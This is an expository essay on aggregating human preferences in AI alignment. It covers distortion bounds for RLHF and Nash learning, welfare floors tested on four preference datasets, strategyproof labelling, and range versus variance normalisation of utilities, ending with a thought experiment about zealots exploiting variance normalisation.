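
### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible damage with a ratio called distortion. They divide the highest average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy a training method produces, and take the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means people may get as little as half the average utility they could have had.

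They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that the log-odds of a choice equal the utility gap multiplied by β, which measures how consistently people choose and is the same for everyone. If someone with the largest possible gap picks the worse answer 1% of the time, β is 4.6. If β were 4 in the example with four people, Ana's utilities would be 1 for A and 0 for B, and the others' would be 0 for A and 0.25 for B. The average utility would then be 0.25 for A, which is 1.33 times the 0.1875 for B.

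Some loss is unavoidable when each person contributes only one comparison. Suppose β = 4.6 and 18.7% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 81.3% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with another, the first group chooses it 99% of the time and the second group 39% of the time, so people choose it half the time overall. Every comparison in the pooled data is therefore equally likely to go either way, and no method can identify the special answer except by chance. Yet its average utility is 0.187, which is 2.3 times the 0.081 of any other answer.

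The table gives the bounds for large β. In the last column, the trained model also has to stay close to the one it started from.

| Method | Distortion with a free choice of policy | Distortion when staying close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Standard RLHF | Between about β and a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

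Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers people would choose at least half the time over those of any other allowed policy. It does this without fitting a reward. If one answer beats every other answer, the policy always gives it. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the policy mixes several answers. The method's distortion is at most 2.34 when β is 4.6, and no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee less. But it doesn't maximise total utility. In the example with four people, it picks B, as the pooled reward does.

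The exponential result for RLHF arises when people mostly compare answers that the starting model rarely gives. Suppose most comparisons involve answer C. The fitted reward for C is then about right, but as a result the rewards fit the rarer comparisons between A and B less accurately. If the starting model almost never produces C and has to stay close to its original behaviour, training can effectively only choose between A and B, where the rewards are least reliable.

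Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, found that this mismatch explains the exponential growth. They studied a version of RLHF that cuts off extreme rewards. If the answers people compare come from the starting model itself, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to β, the best possible rate up to a constant factor. Differences between users alone therefore don't make RLHF fail badly, and developers can reduce the risk by choosing carefully which answers to compare.

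All of these bounds assume a comparison between people. Because β is the same for everyone, a unit of choice noise is worth the same to Ana as to Ben. If Ben's choices are noisier only because he is more tired, the guarantees don't cover welfare. The ratios also depend on where zero is set, as the heart policy's share of the best score does. Adding 0.5 to everyone's utilities would reduce the ratio in the coin-toss example from 2.3 to 1.2.

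### The Sign Estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose the Sign Estimator, a small change to how the reward model is fitted. The standard loss fits the model to how often people choose each answer. The Sign Estimator only counts how often the answer the model scores higher differs from the one a person chose, which pushes the model towards the majority's choice on each pair, regardless of the size of the majority.

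Training on pooled comparisons recovers the right ranking if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. For each person who likes an answer 3 units more than average, another likes it 3 units less. If two answers have the same average utility, half of the choices go each way. If one has a higher average, it gets more than half. The majority choice therefore matches the ranking by average utility, much as the median equals the mean for a symmetric set of targets.

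The four-person example violates this assumption. The average gap is +0.25, and Ana's gap is 3.75 above the average, but nobody's is equally far below it. As a result, the Sign Estimator picks B too. The assumption fails in the same way whenever a few people have a lot to lose and many have a little to gain, which is when comparing the sizes of their stakes matters most.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each of them would be to prefer one chatbot answer to another, across 43,834 pairs. The researchers converted these probabilities into utilities and averaged them to get a target, then trained reward models on simulated choices:

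| Measure | Standard fit | Sign Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the learned and the true average utilities | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs on which the model disagrees with the true average | 12% | 8% |
| The same, with the variance of people's utilities multiplied by 12 | 18% | 11% |

An angle of 0° would be perfect, and a random guess would typically be about 90° off. The simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the gains don't seem to depend on it holding exactly. But the "true" utilities in this test came from choice probabilities, with the same noise for everyone. The experiment therefore shows that the method gets closer to the average in units of choice noise, but not whether that average gives Ana and Ben the right weights.

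### Guarantees for groups

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses the fact that a chatbot often has some information about the person it is talking to. Suppose half of the users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other half have the opposite utilities. Any policy that treats everyone alike gives an average utility of 0.5, while one that can distinguish the groups can give everyone 1.

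Groups often overlap. A person can be both young and a parent, for example, but still gets only one answer. The method keeps a separate policy for each group and answers each person with a weighted mixture of their groups' policies. After each comparison, it updates the policies and weights for all the groups that person belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues prove that each group's distortion, measured against the best single policy for that group, has the same bound that Nash learning gives for the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

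They tested this with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and with ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" that Claude Haiku 4.5 produced while playing different people. The learning methods saw one simulated comparison per person. The figures are the distortion for whichever group did worst, averaged over many runs:

| Policy | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Group method | **1.08** | **1.07** |
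| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Close to random, with no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, Nash learning left its worst-off group with lower welfare than no training did. It raised average welfare across the population but lowered it for several groups. The untrained policy did badly on the sky question partly because a third of its answers were factually wrong.

Judging each group against its own best policy removes some comparisons, because nobody has to decide whether a gain for parents outweighs a loss for coffee experts. Within a group, the method still assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and everyone's choices are equally noisy. The experiments also treat rescaled ratings as utilities, so a point on Ana's coffee rating counts as much as a point on Ben's. A group guarantee doesn't help with a single shared outcome, such as the caution setting.

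### What labels would add

Labelling each choice with an anonymous code for the person who made it would solve several of these problems. From single, unlabelled choices, a developer can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one in which half the people strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some conditions, two linked comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a population and how common each is. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that requires people to rank at least three answers.

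With enough labelled choices, a developer could estimate each person's utilities separately and then add them up. In the example with four people, the estimates would approach +4, −1, −1 and −1, and A would win. The developer could also use a different rule, such as one that favours the worst-off, and could stop someone who answered 500 questions from counting a hundred times as much as someone who answered five.

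In practice, people may not answer enough questions. Aouad and colleagues tried using labels to sort their simulated people into types, with five comparisons from each person. This did better than the standard fit with two types but got worse with three or five, and the Sign Estimator beat it without using labels. Large utility gaps, which matter most to the sum, are the hardest to measure. In 100 independent choices, someone with a gap of 4 would choose the option they prefer less about 1.8 times on average, and someone with a gap of 5 about 0.7 times. Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't help much, since people may remember what they said.

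Collecting more labels can't settle whether choice noise is the right unit. If we double all of Ben's utilities and also double his noise, he makes each choice with the same probability as before. A complete record of his choices would show how consistent he is, but not whether that is because he cares, knows the subject or reads carefully.

Other evidence might narrow the possibilities. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time someone takes to choose can indicate how strongly they feel. People tend to decide faster when one option seems much better to them, but they also decide quickly when they haven't read either answer.

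## Limits on individual harm in four preference datasets

A developer who knows which person made each choice can check how a model affects each person's welfare as well as the total. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, did this with four datasets of real choices. They also worked out how a designer could limit the harm to any one person, and how much worse off that limit would leave everyone else.

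### The impact vector

Suppose a chatbot faces two kinds of choice equally often. In one it picks between a detailed answer and a short one, and in the other between a warm answer and a plain one. Ana, Ben and Chloe gain or lose the following utility when it picks the first option instead of the second:

| | Detailed, not short | Warm, not plain |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | −4 | 1 |
| Chloe | 2 | 2 |

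The impact vector is a list with one number for each feature of the answers. The number for detail is the chance that the chatbot picks the detailed answer minus one half, multiplied by how often that choice comes up. If the detail and warmth choices each come up half the time, a chatbot that picks the detailed answer 90% of the time and the warm one 30% of the time has an impact of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 on detail and −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1 on warmth.

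A person's welfare is the sum of each number multiplied by that person's preference for the feature. Ana's welfare is 4 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.7, Ben's is −0.9 and Chloe's is 0.2. Each of them would get zero from a chatbot that always chose between two answers at random. A welfare of zero doesn't show how well off a person is, because both answers could be good or both could be terrible.

If everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the features, each person's average welfare is the same under any two models with the same impact vector. Welfare is a complicated function of a model's parameters but a linear function of its impact. A requirement such as "Ben's welfare must not fall below zero" is therefore a linear condition, and linear programming can find the best model that meets it, as in goal programming.

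### Kidneys, food, accidents and answers

The kidney data come from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which asked people online which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The food data record 45 choices by each of 19 people involved with 412 Food Rescue, which distributes donated food. In the Moral Machine, a public online experiment, people decided whom a self-driving car should spare.

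The fourth dataset consists of choices between language models' answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected it from 3,603 annotators in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 choices. The answers don't come with a list of features, as patients and food recipients do (years on the waiting list, for example), so the researchers used a language model to turn each answer into numbers, then reduced these to 15 dimensions that people can interpret. They used a method from Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*.

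They then fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices. The table shows how well these models predicted choices left out of the fitting, and how many people, on average, took the majority's side of a question according to their fitted preferences:

| Data | Features | Choices per person | Correct predictions | On the majority's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 5 | 480 | 87.8% | 83% |
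| Chatbot answers | 15 | 57 | 74.5% | 80% |
| Food | 7 | 45 | 79.5% | 76% |
| Moral Machine | 20 | 69 | 60.1% | 71% |

The individual models for the Moral Machine are poor. Their average log loss, a measure of prediction error that weights confident mistakes heavily, was 1.005, whereas predicting 50% every time would have scored 0.69. Any claim about who gains or loses in that dataset therefore relies on weak estimates of what people want.

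In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which direction was better on each feature and disagreed about how much it mattered. In the other two datasets, many features had large numbers of people on both sides. This is partly because of how the chatbot dataset was built. Zhang and colleagues had found that models' ordinary answers were too alike to reveal differences in people's values, so they prompted a model for answers that reflected diverse values. A chatbot choosing among its ordinary answers would probably run into fewer such conflicts.

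People can agree on which direction is better for each factor and still disagree about decisions. Two people may both want food to go to poorer areas and to travel shorter distances, but if one cares mainly about poverty and the other mainly about distance, they will disagree whenever the poorer area is further away. People split more evenly over the food choices than over the chatbot answers, even though they agreed more about direction in the food data.

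### Strength or consistency

"Strength" here can mean how much a person cares about one feature relative to another, which we can infer from their choices. It can also mean the overall size of a person's numbers, which in a Bradley–Terry model measures how consistently that person chooses.

Consistency varied between people in Boerstler and colleagues' study, which ran for ten sessions over two weeks and repeated some of the questions. Each of the 52 people in the main analysis saw three contested cases up to 20 times. On average they picked their own more frequent choice 86% to 88% of the time, but individuals ranged from 50% to 100%. If everyone's views were added up, the view of someone who picks the same patient 95% of the time would count nearly three times as much as that of someone who does so 75% of the time.

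For a single person, consistency seems to track something like strength of preference, since people changed their answers more often when the fitted gap between the two patients was small. But this doesn't tell us how to compare two people. Boerstler and colleagues also found that people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case), so haste doesn't explain the inconsistency. A respondent who finds the dilemma agonising may end up with smaller fitted values than one who applies a simple rule without much thought.

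The size of a person's estimated preferences also depends on how many questions they answered, because Wojtowicz and colleagues' fit includes a penalty that keeps the estimates finite even for someone whose choices are perfectly consistent. Suppose one answer to every question has a unit more detail than the other, and a person always picks the more detailed one. With a penalty the size of Wojtowicz and colleagues', the estimated preference for detail is about 2.1 after 20 questions and 3.9 after 200.

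Boerstler and colleagues scaled each person's weights to the same length, as the heart transplant study did, which removed differences in overall size. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept those differences. The same kidney choices can therefore produce different totals, depending on whether a designer counts people more when their choices are more consistent.

It is also unclear what "worse off" means for people who are judging other people's fates. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, point out that moral preferences are mainly about harm to others. A respondent who disagrees with a kidney allocation policy isn't denied a kidney, and the patients who are denied one aren't in the data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that the sum of people's expressed preferences need not track their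 total welfare. "Harm" fits the chatbot data better, though those annotators were paid to judge the answers and may never have needed them.

### Three rules that leave someone worse off

Here is what several rules would do for Ana, Ben and Chloe:

| Rule | Detailed | Warm | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 100% | 1.25 | **−0.75** | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Pooled training | 63% | 78% | 0.39 | **−0.11** | 0.41 | 0.69 |
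| A random person decides | 67% | 100% | 0.58 | **−0.08** | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Highest total with nobody below zero | 62.5% | 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.63 | 1.13 |

Pooled training adjusts the model until its choices match the labellers' choices on every feature, averaged over all the questions. If 63% of the labels favour the detailed answer, the model picks it 63% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that this has the same effect on each person's welfare as drawing a labeller at random for every question and making that labeller's choice. A labeller who judges ten times as many comparisons as another is ten times as likely to be drawn.

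The proof assumes that the model receives the same mix of questions in training and in use, and that it gives answers in the proportions it has learned. If the developer optimizes it strongly for reward, an answer with a 63% majority can become nearly certain, and Ben's welfare falls towards −0.75.

The third rule is a random dictatorship. For each question, it draws a person at random and picks that person's favourite answer. It differs from pooled training because labellers don't always pick their favourites. Ana prefers warm answers, but under the Bradley–Terry model she chooses them only 73% of the time. A single model that varies its answers can give each person the same average welfare as the lottery, or come as close as the designer likes, so the designer doesn't have to draw people at random.

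Much like Ben, some annotators of chatbot answers were worse off than they would have been under coin flips, whether the researchers maximised the total, pooled the labels or used a random dictatorship.

### How a floor changes people's weights

A floor is a minimum level of welfare that the model must give each person. In the example, a floor of zero limits the chatbot to picking the detailed answer at most 62.5% of the time. At that rate, Ben's loss from detail cancels his gain from warmth, and total welfare falls from 1.50 to 1.13.

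Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that adding a floor is equivalent to changing the weights in the sum. Anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor gets an extra weight η, so a person's effective weight is *w* + η. Everyone else's η is zero. If everyone starts with a weight of 1, Ben's η is 0.5. The group's weighted preference for detail is then 4 − 1.5 × 4 + 2 = 0, so both lengths give the same weighted sum, and the chatbot can mix the two in whatever proportion brings Ben up to zero. Ben's η is also the rate at which raising his floor lowers the total, so raising it by 0.1 would lower the total by 0.05.

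For the chatbot answers, floors removed the harm beyond the chosen limit, but stricter limits lowered average welfare more. Most of this loss came from a few annotators whose floors were binding. If the researchers removed one of these annotators from the data, everyone else gained.

A floor at the baseline can be close to a veto. If one person in a million has exactly the opposite of Ana's preferences, any welfare above zero for Ana puts that person below zero, so Ana can get nothing better than the baseline. The few floors that bind may also do so because of errors in those people's estimated preferences. The researchers randomly split each person's choices in half and used each half to calculate how much each person's participation helped or hurt every other person. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.90 for kidneys, but only 0.39 for chatbot answers and 0.08 for the Moral Machine.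 A designer would want more than 20 answers from someone before giving up much of the group's welfare to protect them.

Floors also protect people only on average. Ben still usually gets a detailed answer, and warm answers to other questions make up for it. That may be acceptable for a chatbot he uses every day, but later decisions can't compensate a patient who is denied a kidney.

### Floors that survive rescaling

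If we double both of Ben's numbers, his choices stay the same, provided he always picks his favourite. A floor of zero also still limits the chatbot to the same behaviour, because Ben's welfare is negative under exactly the same policies as before. If the chatbot's answers are always warm, Ben's and Ana's floors together allow it to pick the detailed answer between 37.5% and 62.5% of the time.

The sum determines where in that range the chatbot ends up, but it changes when one person's numbers are rescaled. On Ben's original numbers, the group's preference for detail is 4 − 4 + 2 = 2, so the best allowed chance is 62.5%. If his numbers are doubled, it is 4 − 8 + 2 = −2, and the best allowed chance is 37.5%. With the floor, the unknown exchange rate can shift the result across only a quarter of the full range of policies, instead of all of it.

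A floor can also be set as a share of each person's best outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested one that let people fall below the baseline by at most 5% of their largest possible gain. Ben's best outcome is worth 1.25, so his floor would be −0.0625, and the chatbot could pick the detailed answer up to about 66% of the time. Doubling his numbers also doubles the floor, so the 66% limit stays the same.

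The researchers also tested a floor set at the same negative number for everyone, but this requires an interpersonal comparison because it treats the same numerical loss as equally bad for each person. A floor of −0.25 would allow detailed answers 75% of the time on Ben's original numbers, but only 69% if his numbers were doubled. Another of their proposals lets people fall below a reference point if the group gains enough in return. This also requires an interpersonal comparison, because somebody has to measure Ben's loss against the group's gain.

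### Overstating how much you care

As with the caution setting, people can gain by exaggerating when their scores are summed. If Ben reports −8 and 2 instead of −4 and 1, short, warm answers now have the highest total, and his true welfare rises from −0.75 to 1.25.

With a floor of zero, the same exaggeration raises Ben's welfare only from 0 to 0.5. But the floor also gives him a reason to hide what he likes. If he claims not to care about warmth, the chatbot can no longer make up for detailed answers with warm ones, so it has to choose the length by coin toss. He still enjoys the warm answers, and his true welfare is 0.25 instead of 0.

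Pooled training rewards people for seeming more certain than they are. When Chloe answers honestly, she picks the warm answer 88% of the time. If she instead picks it every time, the chatbot's chance of giving a warm answer rises from 78% to 82%.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a rule is strategyproof if it uses only which side each person takes on each question, and if an extra vote for an option never makes that option less likely. Random dictatorship and a majority vote on each question are both examples. Ben's report counts the same whether he gives −4 or −4,000, and switching sides could only hurt him.

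Pooled training becomes a rule of this kind if labellers always pick their favourites. This is consistent with the warning in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that annotators can gain by misreporting because pooled training resembles a Borda count, since the two claims are about different uses of the labels. A voter can help a favourite by ranking its closest rival last if the model picks the answer with the highest Borda score, but not if it answers in proportion to the votes on each question.

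Ignoring the intensity of preferences can reduce total welfare when a minority cares far more than the majority. Suppose one person gains 198 from answer A over answer B, while 99 others lose 1 each. Always giving A produces a total 49.5 above the baseline. A random dictatorship gives A 1% of the time, so its total averages 48.5 below the baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that for any random dictatorship there are preferences under which it achieves almost none of the possible welfare, unless the designer gives all the weight in the total to a single person.

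The four datasets contained nothing so extreme. The random dictatorship lost 15.7% of the highest possible total for kidneys, 26.0% for chatbot answers, 31.0% for food and 41.8% for the Moral Machine, with larger losses where people were more evenly split. However, these losses are in units of consistency, so if the person with the 198 is merely very decisive, choosing A 1% of the time may be about right.

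### Training that discourages lying

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a person gains by misreporting the direction of a preference. Ana cares only about a first feature and Ben only about a second. Answer A has half a unit of each, and answer B has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Honest reports give A a total of 1 and B a total of 0.75, so A wins and Ana gets 0.5. If Ana claims to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, A's reported total falls to 0.5, B wins, and she gets 0.75.

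A single labeller can do much more damage. Suppose one answer is excellent for everybody except Ana, and another has a little of what she wants and a lot of something nobody cares about. If she claims to love that feature, she can make the second answer win, which destroys nearly all of the group's welfare for a tiny gain to herself.

Preventing this completely can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with *k* labellers, a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible welfare. For example, ten people might each value a different favourite at 1, the same second choice at almost 1, and everything else at almost nothing. The shared second choice then has a total value of nearly 10, while each favourite has a total of about 1. But a strategyproof method that has to work for every possible set of preferences can only follow one person,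 choose between two options fixed in advance, or pick at random among such rules, so it can't reliably select the shared second choice.

Their remedy is to estimate each labeller's preferences separately, take the median for each feature, and choose the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimates consistent with the data. Labellers can still gain a little by lying because the estimates contain errors, but quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the most that anyone can gain. Other researchers use incentives instead. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a scheme in which honest labellers gain more influence or pay over time.

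The median method avoids the 1/*k* limit by assuming that a model can vary each feature of its answers independently. Without estimation error, only the sign of each median matters, so the method amounts to a majority vote on every feature. It would always pick detailed, warm answers for Ana, Ben and Chloe, which leaves Ben at −0.75. Its guarantee of high average welfare also requires the median preference to be close to the mean. This condition fails in the earlier example with four colleagues, where Ana's strong preference puts the mean on the opposite side from the median. Recruiting more people with the same mix of preferences wouldn't bring the two closer.

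## Giving everyone's utility the same range or variance

A person's choices leave the overall size of that person's numbers open, so a designer can settle it with a rule that treats everybody alike. One such rule gives everyone the same range, with the worst option at 0 and the best at 1:

v(x) = (u(x) − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u)

Economists call the sum of these numbers relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They mainly dropped the part of the independence condition that stops a group's ranking from depending on how strongly people feel. Karni and Weymark (2024) derived the same rule by adding one condition to Harsanyi's. It requires impartiality between two people when their preferences are opposed and equally strong and everyone else is indifferent.

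The main rival gives everyone the same variance, a measure of how widely a person's utilities spread around their average:

v(x) = (u(x) − mean u) / standard deviation of u

AI researchers have taken up both ideas. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposed an AI that would predict how each living person would rate a possible future from 0 to 1, then average the ratings. Hibbard compared this to "one person, one vote". *MPO* (2025) reports that some methods for training language models on several objectives rescale each reward by its mean and standard deviation, though these rewards represent objectives rather than people.

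### How the list of options sets the scale

Each person's dissatisfaction with the shared caution setting is zero at their target, so giving everyone the same range means dividing each person's dissatisfaction by its maximum. On a dial from 0 to 10, the maximum is 24 for Ana, 10 for Ben and 16 for Chloe. Suppose a software update extends the dial to 30. Nobody's target is above 8, but the maximums rise to 84, 25 and 22. The table also gives the totals under equal variance, with every whole-number setting counted once.

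| Rule | Top of the dial | Total at 2 | Total at 5 | Total at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 10 | 1.35 | **0.75** | 1.05 |
| Equal range | 30 | 0.79 | 0.38 | **0.33** |
| Equal variance | 10 | 4.35 | **2.24** | 3.27 |
| Equal variance | 30 | 2.74 | 1.31 | **1.09** |

Under both rules, the update moves the choice from 5 to 8. Ana hates the new settings most, so they stretch her scale most. Her preferences among the old settings now carry less than a third of their former weight, while Chloe's keep almost three quarters.

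Chloe no longer gains by tripling all her numbers, because the division cancels the increase. But she can still lie about their pattern. If she claims that every setting except 8 is as bad as the worst one, then on the short dial the equal-range total is 1.38 at 5 and 1.05 at 8, and she gets the 8 she wants. The same lie works under equal variance.

Leaving unavailable options off the list can lead to bad choices. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives an example from the economist David Pearce, in which five kindergarten children face two options. Under the first, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the list contains only these two options, every child has one at 0 and the other at 1, and the first option wins by four to one. If the list also includes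 outcomes in which one of the other children dies, the missing toy becomes a tiny fraction of the scale for those four, and the second option wins easily.

With two options, then, equal range and equal variance both amount to a majority vote. A designer who rescales everyone's utility afresh for each pair of options can run into Arrow's cycle of disarmament, cold war and hot war. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of equal range, one scaled to the options currently available and one scaled to every possible option in the setting. The second avoids the cycle, but someone has to decide which options count as possible. They warn that a planner who could handpick this reference set could justify nearly any decision.

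### Equal say and the case for variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) give the fullest argument for equal variance, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They write mainly about one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but consider their arguments relevant to comparisons between people too. Their guiding idea is "equal say", meaning that parties with equal weight should have equal influence over decisions.

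One objection to equal range is that it depends only on each person's best and worst options. Suppose there are 100 options. Ana finds 50 of them equally fine and the other 50 equally unacceptable. Ben thinks one option is wonderful, one is dreadful, and the other 98 are about halfway between. Equal range gives each of them a scale from 0 to 1, but two randomly chosen options differ on average by half the scale for Ana and by very little for Ben, so Ana dominates most decisions. Equal variance multiplies Ben's utilities by about seven relative to Ana's.

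In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories are given the same range, the lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so she should tell the truth, even if her confidence in the second theory were far below 1%.

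They also offer two formal arguments. The first treats a set of utilities as a point in a space with one dimension for each option. Somebody who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the decision, so the distance from the nearest indifferent point can measure a person's influence. Ana's utilities for the town's vacant plot are 10, 6 and 0, and the nearest such point in straight-line distance is 5.33, 5.33 and 5.33. Giving everyone the same straight-line distance is equivalent to giving everyone the same variance. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference on any one option, we get equal range, and if we add up the absolute differences, we get a third rule, based on the average distance from the median. A similar choice arose in the heart study, over how to measure the length of each respondent's set of weights.

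The second argument borrows from the theory of voting. Suppose we slightly increase the weight on one party without knowing anything about the others. Equal variance is the only rule under which the decision's expected value to that party rises by the same amount whichever party we choose. If we consider only how often the extra weight changes the decision, and not how much the change matters, the argument instead favors a rule based on the average difference between two random options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance because it is the only rule that both arguments support, though they concede that straight-line distance is "not obviously correct".

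Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who worked with them on the problem, was less convinced. In Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the "big worry" about variance is that it responds to details nobody cares about. In the example of the town's plot, if the garden, playground and car park are each listed once, equal variance makes one of Ben's units worth 1.245 of Ana's, and the garden narrowly beats the car park for second place. If a clerk lists the car park twice, once with white lines and once with yellow, the figure rises to 1.30 and the car park comes second. Equal range ignores duplicates because they can't change anyone's best or worst option.

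One could fix equal variance by giving each option a probability and splitting that probability between duplicates. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues need such probabilities, and suggest using the decision-maker's beliefs, before seeing any evidence, about which options will come up. For an AI system with many stakeholders, someone would have to specify those beliefs, which would then affect how much each person counts. Equal range doesn't need these probabilities, but a system may never find the best and worst of billions of possible plans, whereas it can estimate a variance from a random sample.

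### Armstrong's baselines

Instead of the spread of all options, a rule can use the distance between two reference outcomes. Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) interprets several rules in this way, asking how much a person would give up to move from one outcome to another:

| Rule | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range | Your worst enemy makes all the decisions | You make them |
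| Mean to maximum | Decisions are random | You make them |
| Minimum to mean | Your worst enemy makes them | Decisions are random |

Armstrong's favourite was the second, since an agent's job is to move things from random to best. But a random decision is hard to define, and it includes options that no stakeholder would ever consider. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) therefore replaces it with a random dictator, as in the chatbot example. Each person's utilities are divided by

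u(own favourite) − average u under the random dictator

For the caution setting, the random dictator picks 2, 5 or 8 with equal chances. Ana loses 9 on average, Ben 3 and Chloe 6. Dividing each person's losses by their average loss gives totals of 4 at a setting of 2, 2 at 5 and 3 at 8, so 5 is chosen because it has the lowest total. The choice stays at 5 if the dial goes up to 30, because no dictator would pick any of the new settings, and this makes the method an improvement on equalizing either range or variance.

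Armstrong points out that this method counts people who agree double. Suppose a fourth colleague joins who has the same preferences as Chloe. With the old divisors, the newcomer's vote would only bring 8 level with 5, at a total loss of 3 each. But the random dictator now picks 8 half the time, so Chloe's average loss falls from 6 to 4.5 and Ana's rises from 9 to 11.25. These averages are the new divisors, so the losses of Chloe and the newcomer count for more and Ana's count for less. The total loss becomes 3.47 at 5 and 2.60 at 8, so 8 wins.

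### How powerful is the AI?

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different problem in comments on Armstrong's *Synthesising divergent preferences* (2019). The post scales each utility function by the gap between the best and worst an agent could do for it, and Dai asked how much power the agent is assumed to have. Somebody who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible would gain about eight billion times as much from controlling all of it as from controlling an equal share among the world's people. Somebody whose gains diminish quickly might gain only twice as much. Assuming control of the whole universe instead of an equal share therefore cuts the first person's weight, relative to the second's, by a factor of four billion.

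Armstrong chose the modest assumption, measuring what the person could realistically bring about. Dai replied that two people with identical values would then get different weights if one was more capable. Armstrong answered that the scale is meant to reflect the full effect of the decision, so the gap would be huge for somebody about to program an AI. The weights therefore still depend on capability. They also depend on when the scale is set, because the gap changes as opportunities come and go. Armstrong proposed to fix the scale once and never repeat the calculation, and Dai objected that people would almost certainly regret it. Armstrong called the method "better than all the alternatives I know".

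The extended dial is a small example of Dai's objection. A more capable AI system has more options, and each added option rescales the stakeholders' utilities by different amounts, even if everybody would reject that option.

### A small group that wants to do harm

In 2025 Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals a powerful AI should have, described a thought experiment in which this dependence allows a small group to steer a powerful AI under variance normalisation if the group's strongest wish is to harm other people. An example with three outcomes and invented numbers reproduces the result.

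Suppose 10 people out of 1,000 are zealots who want the other 990 punished for their beliefs. The AI can leave everyone in peace, carry out the punishment or cause a catastrophe far worse than anything the zealots want. Each zealot values the punishment at 1 and the other two outcomes at 0. Each of the others values peace at 0, the punishment at −1 and the catastrophe at some much lower number. The rule counts the available outcomes equally and gives everyone a variance of 1:

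| Worst the AI could do to the 990 | Zealots' total gain from punishment | Others' total loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The punishment itself | 20 | 1,980 | Peace |
| Ten times as bad | 21 | 220 | Peace |
| A thousand times as bad | 21 | 2 | **Punishment** |

The AI never causes the catastrophe, which has by far the lowest total. But including it on the list stretches the victims' scale so much that the punishment counts as only a tiny loss for them, while the zealots' scale barely changes.

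The result depends on the catastrophe having a substantial probability. If we give it one chance in a million and divide the rest equally between peace and punishment, the others' loss is about 885, and peace wins again. Equal range ignores probabilities, so it still favors punishment however unlikely the catastrophe is, with the zealots' gain at 10 and the others' loss at about 1.

Equal variance can also fail in a way that equal range resists. Suppose the AI has a huge variety of options, only one in 40,000 includes the punishment, and the zealots are indifferent between all the rest. Their utilities then vary very little, so the rule scales them up until each zealot gains 200 standard deviations from the punishment. If the punishment lowers each other person's utility by two standard deviations, the zealots' total gain of 2,000 outweighs the others' total loss of 1,980. The same correction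 helped Ben against Ana, because the rule gives more weight to people with rare, extreme preferences regardless of what they prefer.

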